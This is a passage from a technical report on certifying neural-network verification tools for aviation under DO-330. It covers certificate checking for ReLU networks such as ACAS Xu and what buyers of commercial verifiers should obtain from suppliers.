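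Pothon describes how DO-330 treats a similar arrangement, in which a qualified tool checks the output of an unqualified one. The applicant must show that a single error is unlikely to affect both tools, for example because separate teams built them using different technical approaches, and must consider any shared libraries. Two unqualified verifiers that agree would not automatically meet these conditions, and the team would have to keep both programs running.

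For small ReLU networks, checking certificates looks like the best long-term option. The team would qualify only the checker, a much shorter program, and could replace the verifier at any time. EASA (2026) told Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. EASA was discussing AI-based tools, but the reasoning also suits a verifier that produces certificates. The team would still have to show that the certificate describes the right network and property.

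It is too early to depend on this method for ACAS Xu, whose networks have more than twice as many ReLUs as any in the published test of the Imandra checker. A manufacturer could find out with fairly little effort whether the method works on networks this large by trying it on its own properties.

When a company buys a verifier, the supplier becomes responsible for maintaining it, at least for as long as the contract lasts. Under DO-330's procedure for commercial tools, the supplier provides the development records and its own tests. The buyer still has to decide what it needs from the tool, install it, validate it for that use and deal with the certification authority. Before signing, a buyer should ask for the qualification data, a list of known problems, a promise to report new ones, and the right to keep using an old version. If the supplier can't provide these, the buyer may be little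 better off than with an academic verifier whose code it can at least repair.
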